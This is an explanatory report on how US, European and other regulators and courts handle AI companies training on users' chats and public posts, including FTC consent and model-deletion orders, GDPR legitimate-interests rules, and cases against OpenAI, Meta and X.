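A more serious worry is that too few people would volunteer and the volunteers would be unusual. A model trained mostly on programmers' and AI enthusiasts' chats might serve everyone else less well. Opt-in rates can be tiny. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues tested cookie notices on a German shopping website and estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if the site left every box unticked by default.

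Providers could also require people to choose, with no default. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. AI training is probably less popular than organ donation, so providers shouldn't expect 79%. But the experiment shows that a low opt-in rate can greatly underestimate how many people would say yes if asked directly.

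Data collected under an opt-out system is also skewed, because the people who opt out aren't typical. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, people who used several chatbots, or used them for work, were more likely to have opted out. Only 15 people had opted out, so the size of these differences is very uncertain. Still, a provider that relies on opt-outs may lose data from some of its most experienced users and keep data from those who know least about the setting, who are also least likely to have agreed to training.

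Anthropic built Claude into a leading assistant while it still asked individuals to opt in to training. This suggests that a company can compete without using most people's conversations, although Anthropic might have progressed faster with them.

Providers could also pay people who share their chats by giving them a discount on their subscription. One of the people Kwesi and colleagues surveyed said they would be far more willing to use a chatbot if they didn't feel they were "giving out valuable data for free", and some users asked for a discount when GitHub began training on their sessions. The size of a provider's discount would give outsiders their first real idea of how much the conversations are worth to the company.

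## What does US law do about changed terms and broken data promises?

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and an AI company can usually train on adults' data without their consent, but it can't mislead them about what it does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has taken action against companies that broke privacy promises and has made some of them destroy the AI models they had built. It has not yet done this to the developer of a major chatbot for training on people's chats. Private suits over AI training have won people very little so far.

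### The rule from Gateway Learning

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

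When a company breaks a promise that is still in its privacy policy, deception is easy to show. It is harder to show if the company rewrites the policy first, because the new text is then accurate. The FTC first dealt with this problem in 2004, in a case against Gateway Learning, which sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading products.

Gateway promised in its policy not to sell, rent or loan customers' details without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it started renting them to marketers anyway, including the ages and gender of customers' children. In June it changed the policy to allow this, without announcing the change, and kept renting out details it had collected under the old policy. The FTC charged that the original promise was false, that applying the new policy to old data was unfair, and that Gateway had deceived people by breaking its promise to announce such changes. The FTC (2004)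 said the injury included unwanted direct mail.

Gateway settled without admitting it had broken the law. The FTC's final order (2004) required Gateway to get people's opt-in consent before sharing details collected before June 20, 2003. Gateway also gave up the $4,608 it had earned. Howard Beales, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, explained the principle: "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played."

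The order bound only Gateway, and no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning, but the agency has used it again since. In 2023 it accused 1Health, a genetic testing company, of widening the range of third parties it could share data with and applying the change to existing customers, and 1Health paid $75,000.

Anthropic's 2025 change mostly fits the Gateway rule, because it applied to old chats only if people reopened them. OpenAI's April 2026 marketing change more closely resembles Gateway's, because it reversed an earlier promise. OpenAI emailed people and let them opt out, but Gateway had to get opt-in consent for data it already held. OpenAI would have trouble meeting that standard if it shared email addresses it had collected before the change.

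The rule gives people less protection if their provider promised them little. A social network whose 2010 terms reserved a broad right to use posts to "improve" its services can argue that those terms always allowed AI training.

### Is the 2024 warning about AI terms still the FTC's position?

FTC staff applied the rule to AI in a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*. They warned that a company might break the law if it started training AI on consumers' data and disclosed this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

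That sentence is aimed at secrecy, but later in the post the FTC staff wrote that a business that collects data under one set of commitments "cannot then unilaterally renege" on them. On that reading, notice alone, such as an email to all users, isn't enough for data already collected. The staff also noted that people may find it hard to switch to a competitor once a company has attracted them with a privacy promise.

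The post was still on the FTC's website at the end of May 2026, but the agency had removed some others from the same period, when Lina Khan was its chair. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reported that at least three posts on AI topics were gone, and Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* identified one as "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm". A staff post has no legal force, so leaving it online commits the FTC to very little.

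The current leadership's statements are a better guide, and they are mixed. The FTC's present head of consumer protection, Mufarrige (2026), argued in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* that privacy is often a "secondary characteristic" of a product. If people choose a product for other reasons, he said, the company's statements about privacy may be less likely to be material, and a statement must be material to be deceptive. He made an exception for products that companies sell mainly on privacy. Under longstanding policy, the FTC also presumes that express claims are material, which would cover a sentence like "we do not train on your chats".

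Eighteen days after that speech, the agency announced a case against the dating app OkCupid based on such an express promise. So the FTC still seems willing to act when a company breaks one.

It is less clear whether the FTC would now act against a retroactive change as unfair. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, dissented from an earlier AI case partly because unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury. Substantial injury may be harder to prove for AI training than for unwanted marketing calls, which people notice, because one person's chats barely change a large model. A provider that offers an opt-out can also say that people could have avoided the harm. The FTC would probably have an easier case against a provider that trained on opted-out chats than against one that openly changed its default.

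### Orders to destroy models

A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to destroy models or algorithms built from wrongly obtained data. The aim is to stop a company from keeping the benefit of breaking the rules, just as Gateway had to give up its rental income. The FTC first issued one in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data. The table covers later cases in which a company used data to develop AI, or kept or shared data that could be used that way.

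| Case | Promise or duty | What the FTC alleged | Payment | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Face recognition only if users turned it on; photos deleted with the account | On by default for most users; photos kept; faces used to develop its technology | None | Had to delete them |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Legal duty to get parents' permission | Collected children's data without it | $1.5 million | Had to destroy them |
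| Amazon Alexa, 2023 | Users could delete recordings and location data | Kept copies and transcripts | $25 million | No deletion in the announced terms |
| Ring, 2023 | Reasonable steps to keep home videos secure | Let staff view private videos; trained algorithms on videos without consent | $5.8 million | Had to delete those built from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| OkCupid, 2026 | No sharing outside listed groups | Gave photos to an AI company | None | No deletion in the announced terms |

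**Everalbum** ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, it combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets and used the results to develop face recognition technology, including services it sold to other businesses. The FTC's order covered any face recognition model developed with users' photos, even if public images had also been used.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had marketed its Kurbo weight-loss app to children as young as eight, according to the FTC. The company breached the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to get parents' permission before collecting data from children under 13. When the FTC revised its rule under that law in 2025, it said companies need separate parental consent to give a child's data to a third party for training AI.

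Amazon told Alexa users that they could delete their voice recordings. The FTC alleged that Amazon deleted the audio but kept written transcripts in a form it could use for product development. Amazon also gave 30,000 employees access to recordings for at least a year, though many had no need for them. The Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* announced an order that requires Amazon to delete voice data when people ask. The privacy group EPIC quoted another term, which bans Amazon from using data "for the creation or improvement of any data product" after people have asked it to delete that data. This stops future training on the data, but Amazon did not have to undo past training.

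Amazon, which owns Alexa and Ring, is the company on this list that comes closest to being a major chatbot developer. Ring has had to destroy models.

Whether a company paid depended on which law it broke more than on how serious the breach was. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek penalties under the children's law, which is why WW and Amazon paid and Everalbum did not. A company that breaks an existing FTC order also faces fines, which were capped at $43,280 per violation when Everalbum settled. A provider that broke a promise to adults for the first time might therefore pay the government nothing, and a model deletion order could be the only part of the settlement that did it serious harm.

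#### OkCupid's photos and Clarifai

In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, founder of the face recognition company Clarifai, asked the dating app OkCupid for data, writing that it "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this", according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, along with location and other information, and set no limits on their use.

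OkCupid's policy allowed it to share user data with service providers, business partners and related companies, or with others if users first had a chance to opt out. The FTC alleged that Clarifai was in none of those three categories and that users had no chance to opt out. It also accused OkCupid and its affiliate Match of concealing the transfer and trying to obstruct the investigation.

The settlement of March 30, 2026, bars both companies from misrepresenting how they handle data or what their privacy controls do. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) noted that, unlike many earlier orders, the settlement doesn't require them to run a privacy programme or notify users. The law firm called it the FTC's first privacy case under Section 5 since Ferguson became chair.

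Clarifai deleted the photos anyway. It certified the deletion to the FTC on April 7, and on April 16 it told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted the models trained on the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of anything. Clarifai had up to 12 years to use what it built from the photos, and it did not say how long the models were in use.

### Could this happen to a chatbot?

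As of early December 2026, the FTC had not ordered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI to delete a chatbot model. The FTC's 2025 AI cases that Mufarrige listed concerned other issues, such as false claims about what a product could do or how much people would earn from it.

The FTC is investigating AI developers, but apparently not mainly about training. A spokesperson confirmed on September 30 that the agency was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The reports didn't specify what conduct the agency was examining. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

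Model deletion also looks less likely than it did under Khan. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said people view deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", Law360 reported. He added that no option was ruled out but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem."

He has a point about chatbots. Everalbum's face-recognition models were trained in large part on its users' photos. Destroying a chatbot because the provider had trained it on some opted-out chats would also destroy what it had learned from other sources, and millions of people would lose a product they use every day. The FTC could instead order the provider to remove the chats from its datasets and retrain by a set date, or to stop selling the model once a replacement trained without them was ready. Without some such remedy, a provider could keep whatever it gained by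 breaking the promise.

The FTC can also cancel its own orders. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews, to avoid "burdening" AI innovation. The case wasn't about training data. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that the agency had reopened orders on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and had nearly always modified them instead of cancelling them.

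### Clauses that let a company rewrite its contract

American courts have mainly asked whether the customer knew about a change in terms, and they don't treat a clause allowing changes as unlimited permission.

In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website, including a higher price and a clause requiring arbitration. Joe Douglas kept using the service for four years without seeing them. A federal appeals court held that he wasn't bound by the new terms, because customers don't have to keep checking a website to see whether their contract has changed.

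The supermarket chain Safeway tried to avoid that result with a contract that required online customers to check for changes to the terms and to agree in advance to future versions. In *Rodman v. Safeway*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2014 that this agreement didn't bind customers to changes they hadn't heard about. Safeway had to pay about $31 million for charging more online than in its shops, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 2017.

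A federal judge in Texas went further in *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), ruling that the video rental company's arbitration clause was "illusory." Blockbuster could change its terms whenever it liked, and nothing prevented it from applying a change to earlier disputes, so it could cancel its promise to arbitrate after a dispute began.

None of these cases gives a chatbot user a right to keep last year's privacy terms. If the provider sends a clear notice and the user keeps using the service, courts will often find that the user agreed, even if they never read the notice. A pop-up like Anthropic's is much harder to challenge than a silent edit. A ruling that a clause is illusory usually only frees the customer from arbitration.

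A user who got that far would still need to show a loss. It is easy to work out what Safeway's customers overpaid, but hard to put a price on one person's chats.

### Suits over AI training

In January 2025 Alessandro De La Torre, a paying LinkedIn member, sued the company, alleging that it had given private messages to others to train AI. The year before, LinkedIn had turned on its training setting without clearly announcing it, so his suspicion was understandable. He dropped the case nine days later, after LinkedIn showed his lawyers evidence that it hadn't used private messages to train AI. A user who can't see the training data may have to sue to get an answer the company could have published.

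Larger suits about data taken from across the web have gone badly for the plaintiffs. Eight people sued Google in July 2023 for using personal information and copyrighted work to train its models. A judge dismissed the complaint in June 2024 but let them amend it, and the case continued over copyright without the privacy claims. In May 2024 another judge, Vince Chhabria, dismissed a similar suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. He said the complaint was far too long and full of policy grievances that a court couldn't resolve.

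Plaintiffs have done better with a California wiretapping law from 1967. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu said that Google had used its call-centre AI system to listen in without their consent. Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead in February 2025. She read the law as requiring only that Google be capable of using the conversations for its own purposes, so the callers didn't have to show that it had trained on them. Other judges read the law more narrowly. If Lin's view prevails, a promise not to train will protect a company less than a system that makes training impossible.

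In September 2025 a San Francisco jury ordered Google to pay about $425.7 million for collecting data from other companies' apps after people had turned off a setting called "Web & App Activity". It is the largest US verdict over a privacy setting, though the case did not concern AI training. Google said it would appeal. The award comes to about $4.30 each for roughly 98 million people, who waited five years for the verdict.

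That case is still the best precedent for a user whose training opt-out was ignored by a provider. The users could prove what Google collected because their lawyers got access to its internal documents and engineers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's users would need the same kind of access, but OpenAI's terms send most disputes to individual private arbitration.

### The court order that kept deleted chats

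The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying its articles to train their models. It wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced its journalism. The Times and other news organisations worried that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete those chats.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output it would otherwise delete. OpenAI had to store deleted and temporary chats indefinitely, rather than remove them within 30 days, in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

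The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API use, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. As a result, a client who asked ChatGPT about a legal dispute from a personal account couldn't delete the chat, even if their law firm could still delete its drafts on an Enterprise plan.

OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. Some ChatGPT users whose conversations were affected by the order also asked to join the case to defend their privacy, but Wang refused.

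OpenAI and the news organisations later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats, and Wang approved the agreement on October 9. The duty had ended on September 26, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved and logs from certain accounts the news organisations had identified.

By then the two sides were arguing about which conversations OpenAI should hand over. The news organisations had wanted 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search this sample itself and provide only the conversations relevant to the case. It said that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant.

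Wang ordered OpenAI on November 7 to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. The judges relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order that limits who can read the conversations and for what purpose. Stein also reasoned that users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government secretly taps.

The sample was drawn from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, so it could include people who had never deleted a chat. Neither order exempted people who had opted out of training, because the opt-out limits OpenAI's own use of chats and doesn't restrict what a court can order the company to do with them.

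OpenAI fought both orders, so this episode is weak evidence of whether it keeps its promises. But it shows that a court can override a deletion promise that a company intends to keep.

### State laws

State law fills some of the gaps that Congress has left. About 20 states have general privacy laws, and most bar companies from using personal data for purposes incompatible with those they disclosed, unless people consent. It is debatable whether training a chatbot on personal data is compatible with running the service that collected the data, though this would be easier to defend for ChatGPT than for a dating app.

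Under a Minnesota law in force since July 2025, a company that makes a material change to its privacy practices must notify the people affected. It must also give them a reasonable chance to withdraw consent before it uses data it already holds in a materially different way. Connecticut added a similar rule in July 2026. Both rules are weaker than the opt-in that Gateway had to obtain, and a company that never relied on consent could argue that people have no consent to withdraw.

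Oregon's attorney general took a stricter view in December 2024 guidance, which said that a developer can't make training on old data lawful just by rewriting its privacy notice and needs people's affirmative consent to the new use. FTC staff gave a similar warning that year, but Oregon's guidance is based on a privacy statute that the state can enforce.

Other laws concentrate on disclosure:

- Connecticut has also required privacy notices to state whether a company uses personal data to train large language models since July 2026.
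- California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026, including whether it contains personal information.
- A separate California law, in force since 2025, makes clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system that is able to output it. This gives people an argument that their right to deletion reaches the model, though it doesn't tell a company how to remove anything.

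The strongest state laws cover faces, fingerprints and voices. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects such data and lets people sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over face recognition on Facebook. These laws changed what companies did even before anyone sued. When Everalbum first let users choose whether to use face recognition, it offered the choice only in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union, and left the feature on for everyone else.

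Even in Illinois, the law has limits. An OkCupid user there sued Clarifai over the dating photos in 2020, six years before the FTC's settlement, but a federal judge dismissed the case because Clarifai had too little connection with the state.

Most of the general privacy laws leave enforcement to the state, so people can complain about a company that misused their data but can't sue it under those laws. Most also exclude information that people have made public. A Facebook user in Minnesota may therefore have a right to hear about a new use of private messages, but no right to stop Meta from training on 15 years of public posts.

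## What have regulators and courts outside the United States done?

Regulators outside the United States have delayed AI training, got companies to simplify their objection forms, and kept some data out of models, but they have rarely stopped a company from training on people's data by default. On paper, European law is much stricter than American law, but it lets companies train without consent if they meet certain conditions, and regulators have mostly negotiated over those conditions. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million, the best-known penalty in Europe over a chatbot's training, but a court overturned the fine at the first challenge.

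### How European law allows training without consent

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires companies to have one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. Consent is one, but companies that train on Europeans' posts or chats usually rely on another, called "legitimate interests". The UK kept much the same rules when it left the EU.

A company that relies on legitimate interests must pass a three-step test. Suppose Meta wants to train on a photo that a runner posted publicly on Facebook in 2012, with a caption about finishing a marathon.

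1. Meta needs a lawful, real and clearly described interest. Building an assistant that understands the local language would normally qualify, even if Meta does it for profit.
2. Training on the photo has to be necessary. Meta fails this step if it could build the assistant about as well with less personal data.
3. The runner's interests and rights must not outweigh Meta's. This depends on how sensitive the photo is, what the runner could reasonably have expected, and how Meta protects people.

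The second step could be a problem for chatbot providers. In October 2024 the EU's highest court considered the case of a Dutch tennis association that had sold members' details to sponsors. It accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate, but pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. OpenAI and Meta can also ask their users, so they would need to show that data from users who agree wouldn't be enough. Neither company has published figures that would settle this.

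The GDPR lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests, but this right is weaker than an ordinary opt-out because they have to give reasons related to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. Cole reported in October 2026 that Meta's form asks people to explain why they object, although two users who posted about the process online had their objections approved by email. Meta promised to honour every European objection, which is more than the GDPR guarantees.

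Under a separate rule, a company without consent can normally use old data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Regulators consider how closely the two purposes are related, how sensitive the data is and what could happen to the person. The runner posted the photo for friends, which has little to do with training an AI model, but Meta could argue that a marathon photo is harmless.

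If the caption said "first race since chemotherapy", Meta would need more than legitimate interests. To use data about health, religion, politics or sexuality, the company also needs an exception, such as explicit consent or proof that the person had "manifestly made public" the information.

### The European board's opinion on AI models

In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to AI. The board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in response on December 17.

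The board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, but told regulators to judge each case on its facts. It listed safeguards that could tip the balance in a company's favour, such as letting people opt out without giving a reason and leaving some time between collecting data and training on it. Meta's 2025 plan included several such measures.

The board also considered whether a finished model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's privacy regulator had argued that large language models do not store any, which would mean that people's right to deletion covers the training set but not the model. The board disagreed that this is true of all models. It said a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract training data about a person from it, or obtain such data by asking it questions. A company that claims its model is anonymous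 must be able to show this, for example with results from attempts to extract the data.

European regulators could fine a company that trained a model unlawfully or order it to erase part of the training set. If partial erasure isn't possible, they could order the company to erase the whole set or even the model, if proportionate. This remedy is much like the FTC's model deletion orders.

But the board left companies a way to keep a model they had trained unlawfully. If the company later makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect its use. The regulator could still fine the company for the training itself. A company that expects the fine to be small and the model to be valuable might decide to train it unlawfully and anonymize it later.

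### Where the "digital omnibus" stands

The EU is considering whether to amend the GDPR to address AI training. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. One clause, Article 88c, would state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.

As of early December 2026, this is still a proposal. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21, and the European Parliament plans to agree its own in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The two institutions then have to negotiate a final text with the Commission. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October, so the negotiations may be difficult.

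The member states reversed their position on the clause during 2026. They opposed it in a draft dated April 15, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They then kept only a reference to legitimate interests in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that is not binding as an article is. Industry groups complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital would not give businesses enough certainty. The following month the Council restored the clause as Article 88 bis.

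Accounts of what the clause would do differ widely. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's, because the legal ground the clause refers to requires it. A new exception for AI would not allow companies to collect sensitive data deliberately. If they found some in a training set, they would have to delete it or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

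noyb's *AI* (2026), by contrast, calls the clause "digital expropriation". The privacy group expects companies' interests to prevail automatically, even over those of people who have never been their customers, and for data entered decades ago. It also argues that the right to object is no real safeguard because people already have it.

noyb is right that the clause would help companies, since they would no longer have to argue about whether legitimate interests can cover AI training at all. But on Cornelißen's account they could still lose at the balancing step, so the training would not be lawful automatically. The Council would also extend the right to object to AI processing on any legal ground, whereas people now have it only for some. noyb says Germany supported the change, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole. Germany had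 other complaints, including the lack of an impact assessment, so it may still have supported the AI clause.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. It said OpenAI had not told people enough about how it used their data, had no apparent legal ground for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy.

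The Garante agreed on April 11 to lift the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, and ChatGPT returned on April 28. By then OpenAI had explained its training in more detail and given Europeans a form for objecting to it.

OpenAI had added its worldwide training switch three days earlier, on April 25. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Reuters that the switch came from months of work and not from the ban. That could be true, though the ban gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish the work quickly.

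The fine came much later. The Garante decided on it on November 2, 2024, and announced it on December 20. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described it as the first fine over generative AI under the GDPR. The Garante accused OpenAI of five breaches:

- It had not reported the March 2023 data breach to the Garante.
- It had not shown that it had chosen a legal ground for training before it started.
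- Its privacy policy did not tell people enough.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not run an information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023.

In its second accusation, the Garante faulted OpenAI for not identifying a legal ground in advance. This doesn't mean OpenAI could never have had one.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, because the wrong regulator had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an office in the EU normally deals with the lead regulator in that office's country. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. The Garante opened formal proceedings on January 26, 2024, but on February 15 the DPC confirmed that it recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base.

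The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by February 15, and it had sent Ireland its evidence on the ongoing ones. Judge Damiana Colla rejected this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion from the European board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the original regulator has already made a final decision. Colla did not examine OpenAI's nine other objections, so the court did not decide whether the training was lawful.

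The judge's rule is clear and avoids arguments about exactly when a breach ended, but it lets a company change regulators during an investigation. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, although the court made no finding about its motives. Other European regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland, so the remaining questions are mainly for the DPC.

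The Garante has removed the decision from its website and describes the removal as temporary in its notice on *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024).

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", which leaves out at least one case. In 2025 Italy's Garante fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it lacked a legal ground for processing users' data. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the chatbot.

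Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, according to PPC Land. They addressed the question the Rome court left open, though under a different law.

### Ireland's dealings with X, Meta and LinkedIn

Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) the lead regulator for most of them. The DPC has handled AI training mainly by asking companies to change their plans before training begins.

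X had already started using Europeans' public posts to train Grok when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) intervened. In August 2024 the DPC asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order to restrict this training, the first time it had used this power. On August 8 X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed that May, June and July. X made this commitment permanent on September 4, and the DPC dropped the case.

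The case produced a quick, concrete result, but the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. X's commitment also didn't settle what should happen to versions of Grok already trained on the posts. In April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had trained Grok on Europeans' posts lawfully and told them enough about it. If the DPC finds a breach, it can order X to change its practices and fine the company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

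Meta paused its plan in June 2024 at the DPC's request, a week after noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries. Meta had not yet used any European posts under the plan. The DPC let it go ahead in May 2025 after obtaining the simpler form and longer notice described earlier. It also told Meta to report that October on how well its safeguards were working. The report could reveal problems, but Meta would be assessing its own safeguards after months of training.

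LinkedIn also changed its plan after the DPC raised concerns. In the UK, it suspended training on members' data in September 2024 after the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) raised concerns, and didn't resume until November 2025. Meta resumed its British plan in September 2024 after simplifying its objection form. The ICO said that it had not approved Meta's training and that Meta was responsible for showing that the training was lawful.

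Negotiation has a clear advantage for users because it can keep data out of a model before training starts. If a regulator waits and fines a company three years later, the fine can't take children's posts out of the model. But negotiation produces no ruling that other companies have to follow. LinkedIn had no decision on Meta's plan to consult about what the law required, and users don't have one either.

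### The Cologne court's refusal to stop Meta

On May 23, 2025, four days before Meta planned to start training on social media posts, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia's request for an urgent injunction. The court applied the three-step test, and its judgment is the fullest in Europe on this kind of training.

The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in building its AI and that no milder method would work equally well. In weighing that interest against users' interests, it considered that Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could already find, and would remove details such as names and email addresses. People could also object or make their posts private. The court doubted that users who posted before Meta announced its plan in mid-2024 could have expected AI training, but it considered these protections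 sufficient for older posts too.

Using sensitive data was harder to justify. The court reasoned that users who posted publicly about their own illness had made the information public themselves. If someone posted about a friend's illness, Meta had to act only once the friend asked for removal. The court borrowed this approach from EU rulings on search engines, which don't have to check every page in advance for sensitive information.

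The comparison with search engines is weak. Someone can search for their own name, find a page about their illness and ask Google to remove the result. They can't search Meta's training set, and they may not have a Facebook account or know that a post about them exists. By the time they find out, Meta may have trained a model on the post.

The ruling is also difficult to reconcile with a 2023 judgment against Meta by the EU's highest court. That court said that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set if even one sensitive item has no exception. A collection of millions of people's posts will almost certainly contain such an item. The Cologne court thought that applying the ban so strictly would make it very hard to develop AI with such data, and that the EU could not have intended this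 when it passed laws to encourage AI. The Council's proposed exception in the omnibus would solve this problem for companies, which suggests that the existing text does not clearly do so.

The consumer association had also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. Meta planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set. The court held that this was not a combination, because Meta would not link any particular person's Facebook and Instagram accounts. Critics replied that the law does not mention a requirement that accounts be linked.

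All of this was a preliminary assessment in an urgent case, and it could not be appealed further. In August 2025, another German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, rejected a similar application as not urgent enough, without deciding whether the training was lawful. The EU's highest court had not settled the question when these courts ruled, so a later case could still turn out differently.

### Brazil's suspension and China's four clicks

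Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, acted faster than most European regulators. On July 2, 2024, it ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' personal data and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day of delay. Meta had relied on the legal ground of legitimate interests, which Brazilian law also recognises, but the ANPD considered it inadequate because the data could include sensitive information. It also found that Meta had not explained the change clearly, had made objecting too difficult and had not protected children's data well enough.

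The ANPD lifted the suspension on August 30, after 59 days. Meta agreed to notify Brazilians by email and in its apps, and to provide simpler objection forms, including one for people without an account. Adults still had to object if they did not want their data used, but Meta could not use data from the accounts of under-18s until the ANPD finished examining the case.

China has a more specific rule about how easy it should be to refuse. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document its cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, requires providers to offer users a convenient way to stop their chats from being used for training. As an example, it says users should be able to reach the setting in no more than four clicks from the main screen. Providers must also tell users clearly that they collect this data and how to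 refuse.

Chinese regulators expect companies to assess their services against the document before releasing them to the public, although it is not a law. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Counting clicks is a crude test, since a company could put a confusing label on a switch that takes two clicks to reach. But anyone can count the clicks without seeing the company's training data, and the test would have ruled out an opt-out like ChatGPT's original form, which people had to find outside the app.

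The rule leaves training on by default. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published stricter draft rules for humanlike companion chatbots, which would require providers to get separate consent before training on users' conversations.

### Norway and the UK on Meta's business terms

In October 2026, ten Norwegian media companies sued Meta over its plan to crawl business customers' websites, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026). The Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL) supported the companies.

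The Oslo District Court suspended the new terms on October 28 until a final ruling. The industry had gone to court earlier the same week, according to MBL's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026). The order was temporary, so the court did not decide that the terms were unlawful. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority said it would investigate the terms too, Cole reported. The authority enforces competition and consumer law, and can consider whether a company is using a strong market position to impose unfair terms, whether or not personal data is involved.

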